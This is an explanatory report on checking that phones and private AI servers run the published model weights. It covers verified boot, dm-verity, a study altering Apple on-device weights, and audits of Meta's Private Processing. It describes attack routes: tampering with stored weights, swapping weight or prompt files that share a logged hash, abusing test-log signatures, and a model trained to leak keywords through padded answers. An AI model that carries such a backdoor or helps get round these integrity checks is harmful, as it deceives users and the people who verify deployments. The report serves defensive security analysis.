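Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan. The feature was never released, so no one could measure how many users would have compared the root hashes.

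## Does the device check the model that it actually runs?

A phone checks the models built into its operating system whenever it reads them from storage. It may last check a separately delivered model when the download finishes, and the file can change afterwards. A 2026 study of Apple's on-device models found no further check in the software that loads them, although the researchers had to suspend the storage protection to show this. A check at loading time would catch more changes, but the same company usually supplies both the model and the checking code.

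### From download to use

Suppose assistant model 4.1 arrives on a phone intact. It goes through several more stages before it answers a question.

| Stage | Typical check | What could happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The phone compares the files with a signed hash | Malware with enough privileges edits the stored files |
| Startup | The phone verifies its system software and built-in models | Files outside the system area change |
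| Loading | The app may hash the model file | The app later reads changed bytes from storage |
| Execution | Usually none for the weights | Malware changes the weights in memory |

A file can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Documentation from Thistle, a company that makes software for updating devices, gives an example of a check made just before an app uses a model. The update software stores the model next to a signature file. The app runs a command that verifies the signature, then decides what to do with the result. This catches changes made since the download, but another program could still replace the file after the check and before the app opens it. The app can avoid this by reading the file into its own memory once, then hashing and running that same copy.

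Large models make this harder. An app often memory-maps a file of several gigabytes instead of copying it all into memory, so the operating system loads each part when the app reads it. If memory runs short, the system discards some parts and loads them from the file again later. An app could therefore hash the whole file at launch and still run bytes that somebody changed an hour later.

Checking the weights in storage doesn't protect them once they are in memory. Gan and Ghodsi hash weights that have already reached the graphics processor, but their design covers only tampering before the weights get there. The runtime protections in Apple's *Operating system integrity* protect "trusted code as it executes", but weights are data. However, an attacker who changes weights in memory must repeat the change each time the phone loads the model, and anyone with that much access could usually read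 the user's messages directly.

### Verified boot and dm-verity

In verified boot, each piece of startup software checks the next one before running it. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone starts with the Boot ROM, code that is built into the chip at the factory and can't be changed later. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to storage and memory. Most Android manufacturers also build a key into the phone for this purpose.

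Hashing the whole system at every start would take too long and drain the battery, according to Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*. dm-verity is a part of the kernel that checks each block of storage only when the phone reads it. It uses a hash tree like the one in a transparency log, with blocks of storage in place of releases. Suppose the system area holds 4 gibibytes, including some models:

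1. The manufacturer divides the area into 1,048,576 blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one.
2. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a block, and all the hashes together fill 8,192 new blocks.
3. The hashes of those blocks fill 64 more, and the hashes of those 64 fit in one last block.
4. The hash of the last block is the root hash, which the manufacturer signs.

When the phone reads a block of a model, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the stored hash. It then checks the block that contains this hash, and so on up to the root of the hash tree. This takes at most four hash calculations. The tree adds about 34 megabytes, less than 1% of the system area.

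If a block doesn't match, the phone restarts and shows an error screen, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*. Until the owner installs an update, any app that tries to read the damaged block gets an error instead of the data. Android can also enforce a minimum version for the whole system, so an attacker can't bring back an old model by reinstalling the system that contained it.

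Apple's equivalent is the signed system volume, which iPhones have had since iOS 15. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that the file system hashes data when reading it and withholds any data that doesn't match the expected hash. The root hash, which Apple calls the seal, covers every byte of the volume. Each time the phone starts, it checks the seal against a value signed by Apple. This protects built-in models as well as code.

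dm-verity also has a setting for devices with little memory or processing power, which checks each block only the first time the device reads it. The Linux kernel documentation warns that this setting detects changes made while the device is off but misses changes made while it is running.

### Models outside the system volume

A sealed volume can't accept new files between system updates, so a phone has to store any models it downloads on demand outside that volume. Two techniques can give these models similar protection.

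Apple puts its larger language models in cryptexes, sealed disk images that the system attaches at startup. macOS checks that each image matches its seal before attaching it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) lists 28 cryptexes on a Mac with Apple's AI features turned on, one of which holds security certificates. The names suggest a base language model and separate parts for tasks such as summaries and mail replies. iPhones and iPads also use cryptexes for AI, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Boot disk structure in macOS, iOS and iPadOS, and AI cryptexes* (2025).

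The Mac attaches the whole collection of images in less than half a second. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence*, a Mac user reports that two of these images take up 1.9 and 1.5 gigabytes. Hashing just those two in half a second would require processing 6.8 gigabytes per second. The startup check therefore probably covers only a root hash, and the Mac would have to check the rest of the data as it reads it.

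On Linux and Android, fs-verity builds a hash tree for a single file on ordinary writable storage. The kernel then makes the file read-only and checks each part whenever it reads that part from storage, even when an app memory-maps the file. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, an app can get the file's hash almost instantly, whatever the file's size, because the kernel has already computed it.

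However, fs-verity doesn't check whether the file is the right one. An attacker who can write to the folder can still delete a protected file and put another in its place. The app therefore has to compare the file's hash with a trusted value every time it opens the model.

Models from outside developers may depend on weaker checks. In *Security architecture and asset protection for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, a developer asks Apple how it verifies files that it hosts for apps, because the public documentation mentioned only an encrypted connection. Such a connection protects a model only on its way to the phone. This is one developer's reading of the documentation, so it doesn't rule out other checks by Apple.

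### The 2026 study of Apple's models

Agyemang and colleagues tested what happens when somebody changes a model that is already on an Apple device. They collected 1,137 model artifacts, including complete models and loose weight files, from six system images and two devices. They counted 320 model files on a virtual test iPhone, including some used to filter text messages, predict when to finish charging the battery, and rank contacts.

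Besides the iPad models that matched their iPhone counterparts, 51 of the 100 compiled models for Apple TV were byte-identical to a copy from another device's system image. A malicious change that worked on one copy would therefore work on the others, but a single published hash could also cover all of them.

The researchers changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that decides whether to group events or show the most recent ones. The model then gave the opposite answer for seven of eight test inputs and a tie for the eighth. Changing 64 bytes in a model that predicts whether someone will use a widget changed its answer for every test input. The altered models loaded normally, and the researchers found no checksum or signature check on the weights.

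The 16 changed bytes make up about 8% of the model's weights file, which is only 208 bytes long. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could redirect a language model with billions of weights.

The attack also needed far more access than a malicious app would have. The researchers had jailbroken the test iPhone, which removed Apple's restrictions, and they had to suspend the seal before they could change the files. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with full administrator rights can't do this without controlling the startup chain. Restarting the test phone restored the seal and the original predictions, though the researchers argue that someone who controls startup could make a change last. They ran the altered models directly and didn't observe a system service giving a user a changed suggestion.

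Apple describes a check on every read from the sealed volume, but the researchers had suspended the seal when they found no runtime check. Their test shows that Core ML, Apple's software for running models, didn't catch the changes by itself, but it doesn't show that an ordinary iPhone would run an altered built-in model.

The study assumes that Apple's own deliveries are genuine, and it doesn't cover intercepted downloads or malicious insiders at Apple. The researchers didn't report the missing check on the weights to Apple, because exploiting it requires administrator rights on the device. They reported three other findings, including a model that crashes any app that loads it. Apple declined all three as not crossing a security boundary, but it has not had the same opportunity to respond to the missing check.

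Models downloaded on demand may be more exposed than the ones the researchers changed, because they are stored outside the sealed volume, where an attacker with administrator rights on a running iPhone can write. If Core ML doesn't check those files either, an altered download could run without anybody breaking the seal. Nobody has demonstrated this, and cryptexes should prevent it for Apple's larger language models.

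### Checking the hash at every load

Agyemang and colleagues propose that the phone hash each model file when loading it, and say that this would have caught all the changes they made, with little overhead. The added delay looks small for models like these. The 687 weight files they inventoried average about 1.1 mebibytes, so a phone that hashes 1 gigabyte per second would need about a millisecond for each. By comparison, the first load of a text-message filter took between 21 and 384 milliseconds.

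For a language model of several gigabytes, the same check could take seconds. fs-verity saves time when the device reads only a small part of a file, such as an Android app with many unused translations. But a typical language model uses nearly all of its weights for every word it produces, so the phone would still have to hash almost the whole file before the first word. Hashing the file while reading it would reduce the added delay.

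The expected hash should be stored on the sealed volume or in a signed manifest, where an attacker who replaces the model can't replace the hash too. The check should also cover settings. For example, Apple's text-message filter for US English labels a message promotional using a threshold of 0.85, which is stored in a separate file.

The researchers are right that a load-time hash would have caught their changes. But an attacker with the same control over startup could also change the code that compares the hashes. The check would help most against someone who can write to the folder of downloaded models but can't alter the operating system.

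### Models that retrain on the phone

A fixed hash can't identify a model that the phone is supposed to change. Core ML can retrain some models on the device to fit their predictions to one person's habits. Apple marked 11 of the artifacts in the study as updatable. They are copies of three models, including both that the researchers altered. After retraining, each person's weights differ, and nobody can tell from the file alone whether the phone or an attacker changed them.

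One solution is to keep the original model fixed and store the retrained weights separately. In the study, Apple's update process never wrote to the original copies, so a phone could still compare them with a published hash. After each retraining, the phone could sign the new weights with a key in its security hardware. Macs already do something similar for startup settings, which the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, signs with a private key available only inside that computer (Apple, 2026).

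Such a signature would reveal changes made by anyone who couldn't use the key. It wouldn't show that the training code was trustworthy or that the data was genuine, and outsiders would have no published hash to compare with the result.

Gan and Ghodsi offer a partial check for models in which retraining changes only some layers. Their system hashes each layer separately, so a verifier can confirm that the other layers still match the original. An attacker could then tamper undetected only with the retrained layers, but altering a few layers can be enough to change a model's answer.

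The vendor could also use retraining as an excuse to target one user. It could send the woman in the earlier example the genuine model 4.1 and then send a file of "personalized" weights only to her. The base model would match the public log, but her assistant would behave differently. To prevent this, the phone should require a log entry for any weights it receives from a server and exempt only those it computed itself.

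### Who checks the checking code?

Even if the woman's phone makes every check described above, the vendor could send her a system update that accepts M′ and reports the hash of M, because the vendor wrote the code that makes the checks. The Android Open Source Project warns that malware with high privileges can also give false information to the programs that look for it.

A hardware root of trust, such as a Boot ROM, stops anyone without the vendor's key from replacing the checking code at startup, but the vendor can still sign any code. Apple describes its Boot ROM as "implicitly trusted".

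Apple's signing system also works device by device. By default, a Mac that installs system software requests a signature from Apple's server that includes its chip's unique number and is valid only on that chip. The same server handles iPhones and iPads, according to Apple (2026). The purpose is to let the server refuse to approve an old, vulnerable version, even for a device that has never received the newer one. But because each request identifies the device, Apple could in principle approve a special build for that device alone. Two owners who want to compare their systems should compare hashes of the software, because the signatures differ even when the software is the same.

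Remote attestation lets somebody outside the phone check which software it started:

1. During startup, each stage records the hash of the next one in protected hardware before running it.
2. An outside verifier sends the phone a random number, so that the phone can't reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the number together with the recorded hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of known releases.

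An operating system can't easily falsify this check, because earlier software recorded the system's hash before it started. Operators of private AI services use similar attestation for their cloud servers.

The verifier still has to trust whoever certifies the hardware's keys. If the phone's vendor does this, it could certify a key that it holds and sign a false statement. Attestation also describes the software that the phone started, so it can miss malware that takes over later. The startup record doesn't include a model that the phone downloads afterwards unless the operating system hashes the model when loading it and adds the hash to the record. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can work with fs-verity's hashes, so some of the necessary software already exists.

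The owner can check the model from a second machine by copying the file to a computer, as in Google's procedure for Android apps. The computer then calculates the hash instead of the phone's software. fs-verity makes a more efficient check possible because a device can export a file's hash tree. The computer could request random blocks of the model and use the tree to check them against a published root hash.

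This proves that the phone has the published model, but not that the phone runs it. A phone could be programmed to store both packages, send M to the computer and use M′ to answer questions. The second package would take up several extra gigabytes, which an owner might notice if the phone reported its storage accurately. Reading the storage with the phone switched off would avoid relying on the phone's software, but encryption usually makes this impractical.

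Mac owners can also lower the security setting and start a kernel they built themselves, so Apple no longer supplies all the checking code. Some decryption keys then become unavailable, and the computer is easier to attack. Apple doesn't let iPhone owners turn off the protection of the system volume.

A public log of system images, such as the one for Pixel phones, makes a dishonest check harder to hide. If everyone receives the same logged system, the vendor would have to put the dishonest check in every copy. Researchers could then look for it, but it might be only a few instructions in several gigabytes of compiled software. If the vendor sent the woman a different system, attestation to an independent verifier could expose the difference.

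## What have audits found in the logs behind private AI services?

In 2025, two audits of Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp found several ways a server with the wrong software or weights could pass a check against a public log. Meta fixed most of these flaws before launch. The audits are useful beyond WhatsApp because such services already combine remote attestation with a public log, which phones rarely do for the models they store.

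A private AI service uses a company's servers to run models that are too large for a phone, but tries to keep the company from reading the user's data. The server has to decrypt messages to summarize them, so encrypting them on their way to the server isn't enough. The phone also needs to check which software will decrypt them.

### Checking the server before sending anything

The services differ in detail, but the basic sequence is the same:

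1. The server starts its software in a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory so that administrators can't read it, and computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has started.
2. The phone asks to connect and sends a random number.
3. The server creates a new key pair. The processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the new public key and the phone's random number.
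4. The phone checks that a genuine processor signed the report and that the measurement belongs to software in the public log.
5. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts its request so that only this server can read it. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.

The report has to cover the public key because an attacker could otherwise pass along a genuine server's report with his own key. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found that an early version left out the random number that prevents the reuse of old reports (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). Someone who extracted the private key from one server could then have impersonated that server indefinitely from an ordinary computer. The auditors rated the flaw high-severity, and Meta fixed it.

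A match with the log means only that researchers can examine the same software that the phone is about to trust.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its devices. It records each production release of the server software in a public append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a logged release. A server with unlogged software may still receive the request but can't decrypt it.

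One of Apple's requirements for the service is non-targetability, meaning that nobody should be able to attack a particular user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system. This requirement covers a gap in the log check. Attackers could take over one server out of thousands by tampering with its hardware, and its measurement would still match the log, so phones would accept it. If the attackers could also steer a particular user's requests to that server, they could attack that user's data without compromising any other server.

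Apple tries to make such steering impossible by hiding who sent a request. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's network address. One-time credentials show that the request comes from a legitimate device without identifying it, and the system that selects the servers has no access to the user's identity.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's service, Private Processing, can summarize unread WhatsApp messages or suggest wording. Its stated goals also include non-targetability, and it similarly hides users behind a relay, run by the internet company Fastly. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a summary of the other audit, says that Cloudflare keeps the logs of system images and prompt hashes.

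A phone connects to a server called the Orchestrator, which passes the messages to a second server that writes the summary. A third server uses another model to check whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The phone verifies only the Orchestrator, whose software then verifies the other two servers in the same way.

When Meta releases a new file, it sends the hash to Cloudflare, which logs it and returns a signed, dated statement. The server passes this statement to the phone, which checks it with a Cloudflare key built into WhatsApp instead of searching the log itself. The phone therefore doesn't need to connect to Cloudflare, but the protection depends on how thoroughly WhatsApp checks the statement.

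### Do the logs cover the weights?

Meta's log covers the model weights. *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that Meta has since revised, lists separate sections of the log for the language model, the prompts, the system images and several other components. Meta makes the software available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and prompts private, so an outsider can see that the weights have changed but can't examine the new ones.

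*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), the full report of NCC Group's audit, describes one partial exception. At the time, the summaries came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download. If Meta had logged the original files unchanged, an outsider could have computed their combined hash and looked for it in the log. But any conversion of the files would have changed the hash, and the model that checks the summaries was private.

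A harmful model could leak information even from a protected server. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to add many invisible characters to its answer whenever a message contains certain keywords. Someone watching the encrypted traffic couldn't read the answer but could see that it was unusually long. The auditors rated this issue low severity and recommended padding the answers to hide their length. Meta left it unresolved, replying that a sophisticated attack would reveal only minimal information about unidentified users.

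Apple's promise for Private Cloud Compute is about code, but the measurements may also cover the model weights, because the servers appear to load their models in sealed disk images like the cryptexes on a Mac. It is less clear whether an outsider could match a log entry to the exact weights used to answer a request.

Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models on attested servers, includes a hash of the weights in the configuration that the server attests. This hash is the root of a dm-verity tree over the model's files. If the weights change, the server's measurement no longer matches the public record. Because the models are open, a customer can download the same weights and compute the hash independently.

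Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run larger Gemini models for phones. The service uses attestation to check the servers before a phone sends data. Google has described in some detail how it protects the servers and their software, but there doesn't appear to be a public list where outsiders can look up a hash of the Gemini weights.

### What the auditors examined

Six Trail of Bits consultants reviewed Meta's system in February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had full access to the source code and working servers, and tested the servers with altered startup files and host software. They assumed that attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the machines.

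NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. Its consultants mainly read source code, with some testing in development environments.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Total findings | 28 | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or Meta accepted the risk | 8 | 5 |

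The severity ratings aren't directly comparable, because NCC Group's also reflect how hard a flaw is to exploit. Neither company reviewed Cloudflare's or Fastly's systems, so the audits cover how Meta used the log but not how Cloudflare ran it.

Five of the Trail of Bits findings bear directly on the log:

| Flaw | Severity | Status in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Phones didn't check which log a signature came from | High | Fixed |
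| Outsiders couldn't reproduce the system images | High | Partly fixed |
| Hashes of weights and prompts left out the file names | Low | Not fixed |
| A failed check of the weights didn't stop the server | Low | Fixed |
| Signatures never expired | Informational | Fixed |

### Signatures from a test log

Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, some only for testing, and identified each by a label called a namespace. Each signed statement included the namespace, but WhatsApp didn't check it.

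Hess and colleagues describe how a dishonest engineer could have used this. The engineer builds a system image that records users' messages and submits its hash to a test log, which has few access controls and is not monitored. Cloudflare signs the hash as usual. The engineer starts a server with this image and directs requests to it. Phones accept the server because the signature is genuine and matches the measurement. Researchers reading the main log see nothing unusual.

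The same flaw could have let one kind of server stand in for another. For example, the Orchestrator could have sent messages to the server that checks summaries instead of the one that writes them. NCC Group reported a related problem and rated it low.

The auditors recommended building the expected namespaces into WhatsApp and the Orchestrator. Meta fixed the flaw and says phones now reject any server whose signature comes from an unexpected namespace.

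### Signatures that never expired

Each signature also included a date, which WhatsApp ignored. Suppose researchers discover that an old system image leaks messages and Meta replaces it. A dishonest engineer could start a server with the old image months later, and its signature would still verify.

Trail of Bits rated this informational, while NCC Group rated it medium with a high impact. NCC Group's rating seems more accurate, because an attacker needs only an old image with a known weakness and doesn't have to forge a signature. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Meta could eventually have blocked the old image by updating WhatsApp, but such an update can take up to three months to reach users' devices.

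Meta's first fix made every signature expire after 90 days. However, a server running in a protected virtual machine gets the time from its host, whose clock could be set back to make an expired signature look valid. To prevent this, the phone includes its own time in the request, and the server uses whichever time is later.

The current rules are stricter for software than for models. According to Meta, signatures for the base system image expire after weeks, while those for models last for months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked files every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. Because the server supplies the list, a dishonest server could supply one from just before a file was revoked, but for no more than a day.

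### Files that could trade places

To log a model or a set of prompts, Meta hashed each file, put the hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result. The names determined the order but weren't part of the hash, so files could trade places like the two adapters in the earlier example of a manifest without paths. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompt files:

| Position | Folder that reviewers see | Folder on the server | Contents in both |
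|---|---|---|---|
| First | summarize_long_conversations.json | ignored.json | Long prompt |
| Second | summarize_short_conversations.json | summarize_long_conversations.json | Short prompt |

Both folders have the same hash, but on the server the short prompt has taken the place of the long one.

The same trick could work with weights. A dishonest engineer adds a second, harmful set of weights to the folder under a name that the software never loads. Reviewers pay little attention to it, and Cloudflare signs the folder's hash. On the server, the engineer renames the files without changing their order, so that the software loads the harmful weights. The harmful weights must be in the folder before it is logged, so a careful reviewer could still find them.

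The auditors' main concern was that harmful weights could contain a program, because Meta stored its models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Meta replied that it had designed private files so that they couldn't run unmeasured code, and had since strengthened this protection. It also said that its code reviews and access controls made the attack less feasible while it considered longer-term changes.

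Meta's reply doesn't address the whole problem, because a swapped prompt or a slanted set of weights changes the answers even though it contains no code. The auditors' report lists the flaw as resolved in its opening summary but as unresolved in the detailed finding. The unresolved status fits Meta's reply better.

### A failed check that stopped nothing

When a server starts, one program compares the weights and prompts with their logged hashes, and another starts the AI service. Meta had set the check to run first but hadn't made the service depend on the result.

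Trail of Bits tested this by altering a file so that its hash no longer matched. The check failed with an error, but the service started anyway. The phone could not detect this because the server's system image was genuine and its measurement matched the log.

This was the simplest way for the wrong weights to pass, because the engineer didn't need a hidden file, a test log or an expired signature. The auditors probably rated the flaw low because they were focused on stolen messages, but it was more serious than that rating suggests for anyone worried about an altered model. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the system would detect changed weights at startup and refuse to use them. The version that Trail of Bits tested detected the changed weights but used them anyway.

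Meta fixed the flaw. The auditors also recommended regular tests in which someone alters each type of file and confirms that the server won't start. Tests that use only correct files would not have revealed the problem.

### Images that nobody outside could rebuild

Meta planned to release its system images, but outsiders couldn't build them from public source code and compare the results. Hess and colleagues point out that changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor.

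Meta's own staff could have missed such a change too. An employee had compiled the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, by hand and stored it in an internal folder. The auditors describe an attack that begins there:

1. A developer replaces the bootloader with one that compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash.
2. Meta includes it in a routine release, and Cloudflare signs the hash of the new image.
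3. The developer prepares a harmful startup file and keeps making small changes until the first 4 bytes of its hash match those of the genuine file. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.
4. The weakened bootloader accepts the file, and the developer gains full control of a server that phones trust.

The log would contain the correct hash of the weakened image, but normal tests would show nothing wrong. The auditors thought it highly unlikely that anyone would ever discover such a backdoor.

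Meta replied that it now builds its software automatically and verifies where each part comes from, and that it was working toward reproducible builds. The automated builds and checks make it harder for one employee to slip in an altered file, but they don't let outsiders confirm that an image matches its source code, so the auditors considered the flaw only partly fixed.

Access to the images is also somewhat narrower than the auditors expected. NCC Group understood that almost anyone who accepted certain terms could obtain them, while Meta's later white paper offers them to "eligible researchers". Meta may also delay releasing an image, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced.

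### Genuine measurements on dishonest servers

Some attacks could run a harmful program without changing the measurement that was checked against the log. The host gave each protected virtual machine a small disk of settings that the measurement didn't cover. One of the settings files could make the system load an extra program. The startup script also copied any file with the right type of name from a folder meant for Cloudflare's signed statements. In the auditors' example, an attacker puts a harmful program in that folder under the name "evil.json", and the server runs it but still reports the measurement of the genuine image. The auditors rated this flaw high severity, and Meta fixed it.

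An attacker could also forge the whole report. Every AMD processor of this type has its own signing key, and researchers have extracted such keys from chips. Hess and colleagues found that some were freely available online and that AMD still issued certificates for them. WhatsApp accepted a key from any of these processors, including ones Meta had never owned. With one stolen key, an attacker could run a fake server and claim any measurement in the log. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the attacker would still need access to part of Meta's network to intercept requests.

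Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorized processors in an external log and considers this sufficient. Trail of Bits called the problem partly fixed. NCC Group listed it as not fixed but judged that Meta's plan would solve it if phones also checked that the processor was on the list.

### Reaching one particular person

Most of these attacks would affect whoever happened to reach the dishonest server. To target a particular person, the attacker would also have to get past the anonymous routing, which the auditors found ways to do.

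A phone uses an anonymous token to prove that it is a genuine WhatsApp client. It got the public key for these tokens from Meta's server each time it requested a new token, about every two days. Meta could have given one user a key that nobody else had. That user's later requests wouldn't have carried a name, but the token would have worked only with that key, so Meta could have recognized the user and sent their messages to a compromised machine. Another key, used to encrypt requests sent through the relay, had the same weakness.

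This is targeted delivery of a key instead of a model. Combined with the test-log flaw, it could have sent one person's messages to a server running software that never appeared in the main log. The auditors rated both problems with the keys as medium severity, and Meta fixed them. Fastly now distributes the keys in signed files, so Meta can't choose which user gets which key without Fastly's help.

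A weaker form of targeting remains possible. Meta and Fastly route traffic through regional centers, and Meta has about 100 of them. An employee could send all requests from one region to a single data center, then compare when a phone fetched its token with when somebody first used one. Trail of Bits rated this finding informational. Meta replied that such timing attacks would be difficult once many people used the service, and that it planned to weaken the link between the two times.

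Anonymous routing has to prevent targeted delivery because the log doesn't force everyone onto the same model. Under Meta's current rules, a phone accepts a file that has a valid signature from the right namespace, hasn't expired and isn't on the list of revoked files. The file doesn't have to be the only current version. Model signatures last for months, so a server could use any of several logged models and still pass these checks. If the rules allowed only one hash per version, outsiders could notice the extra models.

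### Relying on Cloudflare

Meta's log isn't a Merkle tree. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that Meta's documents used "inclusion proof" for what was only a signature on a hash, and recommended more accurate wording. Meta now states in a footnote that the log is a simple one maintained by a third party, but the main text still calls it append-only.

A phone therefore has to trust Cloudflare that a signed hash appears in the list that researchers read. Outsiders also have no proof that the list still contains all its old entries, as with Firefox's list of translation models. Trail of Bits rated this reliance on a single party's honesty as "informational" in severity, and Meta has not resolved it.

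Having Cloudflare, a separate company, keep the log is better than having Meta keep its own. But Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the protection ultimately depends on Cloudflare's fear of damaging its reputation. Trail of Bits excluded cooperation between the two companies from its review. If they cooperated, Cloudflare could sign the hash of a special image or model and leave the hash off the public list, and a phone that received the signature would accept that image or model.

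## Who would notice a targeted model, and how likely are they to?

If a targeted model is missing from the public log, only a phone that checks its model against the log can reveal it. Random checks on a few phones would almost certainly miss a single victim. If the model is in the log, anyone can see the extra entry, but the entry doesn't show who received the file or what it does. Experience with website certificates suggests that more than a year can pass before anybody reacts to a suspicious entry in a public log.

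### Random checks for an unlogged model

Suppose a randomly chosen share p of all phones compare their model with the log and report a mismatch. A sender gives k phones a model that isn't in the log. Each targeted phone has a probability of 1 − p of not being a checker, so all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them reports the model is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

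Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, uses the same formula for browsers that check website certificates at random.

| Share of phones that check | 1 target | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 1,000 phones out of a million (0.1%) check their models, they will probably expose a sender who targets 1,000 people, but they have only a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing a sender who targets a single person. For a 95% chance of detection, about 0.3% of phones must check if there are 1,000 targets, about 3% if there are 100, and 95% if there is only one.

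Repeated checks improve the odds if phones are selected at random again every day. At 0.1% a day, a model that stays on one phone for a year has about a 31% chance of being checked. If the sender restores the normal model after a day, the chance is 0.1%.

These figures hold only if the sender can't tell which phones check. If the checkers are volunteers who connect their phones to a computer, as Google's procedure for Android apps requires, they are probably security researchers and enthusiasts, whom a careful sender could avoid. If the sender can recognize and skip nine out of ten checking phones, the chance of exposing an attack on 1,000 people falls from 63% to about 10%. To prevent this, each phone should privately choose at random whether to check, after the download has finished.

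If every phone refuses to run unlogged models, the number of targets no longer matters. The sender must log M′, the package made for one woman, before her phone will run it.

### Random checks in Chrome

For years, Google's Chrome browser has checked a random sample of logs' signed promises to add certificates, to see whether the logs added the certificates. The engineer Chris Thompson told Lehmkuhl (2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*) that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000. This was enough to catch a log, Sabre 2025h1, that had failed to add certificates in time.

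His colleague Joe DeBlasio wrote that the system "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for finding unintended faults. He thought the sampling rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude for the system to be effective against targeted attacks. This fits the formula, since a faulty log affects many connections and a targeted attack may affect only one.

Chrome keeps the rate low partly for privacy, because a report can reveal which website somebody visited. By default, a browser can send at most three full reports in its lifetime. A phone that reported the hash of its model would reveal much less, perhaps its chip type and its owner's language. A model vendor could therefore check far more often than Chrome does, and has little reason not to check every phone.

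### Reporting a failed check

A check on the woman's phone protects her, but it exposes the sender only if somebody else learns that the check failed. agwa.name (2018), a blog post about browsers, argued that an error message about a misbehaving log would confuse most users, so the browser should automatically report the problem to an authority such as its maker. For AI models, the phone's maker may also be the sender, so the phone should also send the report to somebody independent.

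A failure report should include the package's hash and signature. Downloads sometimes arrive damaged, so a vendor with a million users might receive a hundred harmless failure reports for every real one. But a damaged package also fails the signature check, so a package with a valid signature and no log entry needs another explanation, such as a stolen key, a dishonest employee, or a release team that forgot to log it.

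### Twelve certificates that nobody questioned

A sender who logs the targeted model avoids all these alarms, and detection then depends on people who read the log. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a case where log monitoring failed to catch unauthorized certificates promptly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate company called Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's authorization for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned about them only in September 2025, from outsiders.

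Cloudflare should have been better placed than almost anyone to notice. It runs certificate logs and a monitor that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. But the monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand, and had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy. When two people reported the problem privately, staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

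A model log could be just as noisy. If a vendor released a new version every month in 400 variants, the log would gain 4,800 entries a year, and an alert for each new hash would soon become useless.

More staff would help only if they checked whether the logged entries were authorized. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's security engineers take turns watching certificate logs, aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours, and review open cases every week. Their monitor checks whether the logs are available, consistent and complete, but not whether a website's owner asked for a certificate.

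Cloudflare could at least recognize the false entries once it looked, because it knew which certificates it had requested. Treitz explicitly assumes that a monitor knows which certificates are genuine, because otherwise it could not identify a dishonest certificate company. For AI models, only the vendor knows which entries are genuine, so nobody outside the company can recognize one it added for a bad reason.

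### What a monitor would need to know

A monitor who sees a second hash for version 4.1 can't tell from the hash whether the two packages differ in a build date or in every weight. To find out, he or someone he trusts needs access to the files. Transparency.dev suggests something similar for ordinary software, where a third party examines a package for known vulnerabilities and records the result. An auditor could examine models this way without making the weights public.

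The monitor also needs release notes that give each entry's date and purpose, and an explanation of why each variant exists. Outsiders can partly test an explanation like "Japanese, chip C" by asking someone with such a phone for its model's hash, but they can't test one like "Quality experiment 7".

The most revealing figure would be the number of phones that received each hash. The vendor could publish it, but a dishonest vendor could invent a number for M′. Random reports from phones would provide a check. Suppose version 4.1 has 400 variants on 2,500 phones each, and M′ is on one phone:

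- If 0.1% of phones report their hash, the average variant produces 2.5 reports. By chance, about 33 of the 400 legitimate variants produce none, and M′ almost certainly produces none either. It is one of about 34 unexplained entries.
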